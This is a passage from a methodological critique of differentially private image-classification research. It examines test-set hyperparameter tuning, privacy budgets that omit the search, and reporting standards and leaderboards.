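Creating a validation set is easy, however. Gong and colleagues set aside 5,000 training images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Any researcher can do the same and still report accuracy on the standard test images.

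**Holding out training data lowers accuracy.** This objection is more serious in private training, where a smaller training set also means more noise for the same ε. But a researcher can avoid the loss by splitting the test set instead. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and the other 5,000 for the final score, all 50,000 training images remain available. The standard error of a 66.5% accuracy rises from 0.47 to 0.67 points, and the score is no longer strictly comparable with results on all 10,000 images. Splitting the test set would reduce precision less on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs that Mokhtari and colleagues recommend as a benchmark. It has 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images, so tuning on half the test set would leave almost 27,000 images for the final score.

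Private training is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, Bao and Bindschaedler needed about 91 seconds per epoch to train a CIFAR-10 network from scratch with DP-SGD, compared with 11 seconds without privacy. At that speed, a run of 200 epochs takes about five hours. De and colleagues' method takes eleven times as long, or more than two days per run, so searching even ten settings on the same processor would take over three weeks.

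These costs help explain why papers report so few runs, and they discourage private selection, which needs a random and sometimes large number of runs. But they don't justify test-set tuning, because comparing finished models on validation images takes no more training than comparing them on test images. Extra training is necessary only if the researcher wants to retrain the selected model on all the data or with a new seed.

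The benchmark data are public, so one can reasonably argue that the hyperparameter search harms no one. But this doesn't show that a user with sensitive data could get the same accuracy at the stated ε.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues say they leave the hyperparameter search out of ε because it adds the same privacy loss for every method. On this view, if every method goes through the same search, counting it would raise every ε equally and leave the comparison unchanged.

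Their own search departs from this slightly, because they tried an extra batch size for one of the baselines on a dataset of celebrity faces. The difference may be larger on the other two datasets. For a version of MNIST with few examples of the digit 8, they list two learning rates, two momentum values and three batch sizes. They also list six values for the rate at which a method shifts weight between groups, a setting that plain DP-SGD doesn't have. If they tried every combination, they tested 12 for DP-SGD and 72 for each method that reweights groups.

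This inequality probably doesn't explain their main result. On the modified MNIST, their method reached 75.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 62.8% for the closest competitor. That competitor also reweights groups, so it had the same settings to tune.

Even a search of exactly equal cost can change which method wins, because some methods lose more accuracy than others when ε shrinks. Bao and Bindschaedler compared De and colleagues' method with one by Tramèr and Boneh, which trains on hand-crafted image features. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

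| ε of each run | Tramèr and Boneh | De and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.40% | 78.74% |
| 4 | 69.74% | 69.45% |
| 2 | 66.96% | 62.90% |
| 1 | 60.88% | 56.80% |

If only the final run counts toward the privacy budget, De and colleagues' method scores 6.3 points higher than Tramèr and Boneh's at ε = 8. If private tuning doubled the ε of both methods, a total budget of 8 would leave ε = 4 for each method's final run, and the two would be level. If tuning multiplied ε by four, each final run would get ε = 2, and Tramèr and Boneh's method would score about 4 points higher. The equal-cost argument therefore holds only for methods whose ranking stays the same at smaller budgets.

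Cairney-Leeming and colleagues' second reason is that choosing settings privately would add noise and make the comparison less accurate. The noise would be negligible for overall accuracy on thousands of validation images, but their concern is reasonable when worst-group accuracy depends on very few images. If the smallest group had 50 validation images, replacing one could change its accuracy by 2 points, and a private comparison at ε = 1 would need Laplace noise with a scale of about 4 points.

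They acknowledge that their results leak information about the validation set and say this would be unacceptable in a real application. The stated ε = 1 also excludes the privacy loss from the search's other runs on the training records.

### Rules for reporting

Ponomareva and colleagues' guide addresses tuning most directly. It recommends that authors state whether their privacy guarantee covers tuning and, ideally, give a second guarantee that does. Authors can follow this advice without changing their experiments. The advice doesn't address tuning on test data, though, because a paper can fully account for privacy loss and still report inflated accuracy.

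Bao and Bindschaedler cover both faults in a ten-item checklist. Five items concern whether a method works across different training settings, datasets, network architectures and privacy levels, and in combination with other techniques. The other five concern reliability: public code, multiple runs, statistical significance, an account of the hyperparameter search, and an ablation study. In explaining the item on the search, they recommend using separate validation and test sets and reporting the privacy cost. Splitting that item in two would make the checklist more informative, since a paper can follow one recommendation and not the other.

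Gong and colleagues' benchmark software offers only the synthetic and the noisy real validation sets for choosing a classifier, so researchers who use its standard evaluation avoid tuning the classifier on test data by default.

Mokhtari and colleagues propose more general standards for private image classification. They recommend the medical datasets EyePACS and CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays, alongside CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To make results comparable, they fix ε at 1, 3, 5 or 8 and set δ to the largest power of ten that doesn't exceed 1/n, where n is the number of training records. They also want authors to specify the privacy accountant and any public data used for pretraining.

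Their proposals include no rule about which data to use for tuning or whether ε should cover the search. Yet their argument for naming the accountant applies equally to tuning, because leaving a search out of ε, like using a tighter accountant, can make a result look better although the training is identical. They are careful about a smaller use of private data. They note that normalizing images with the training set's mean and variance weakens privacy, and they add noise to those statistics.

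Mokhtari and colleagues also started a public leaderboard that records ε, δ, the accountant and the public data behind each result. Anyone can propose an entry. The FAQ encourages contributors to publish their code, model weights and public data where possible, but it has no requirement about hyperparameter tuning.

New entries count as unverified until someone reproduces the result and confirms that the privacy proof appears correct. This check can catch programming errors and faulty proofs, but it may miss both tuning faults. Rerunning the published code with the published settings will give a similar score on the same test images, however the original researcher found those settings. To detect these faults, the verifier would also need the search code and a record of every run.
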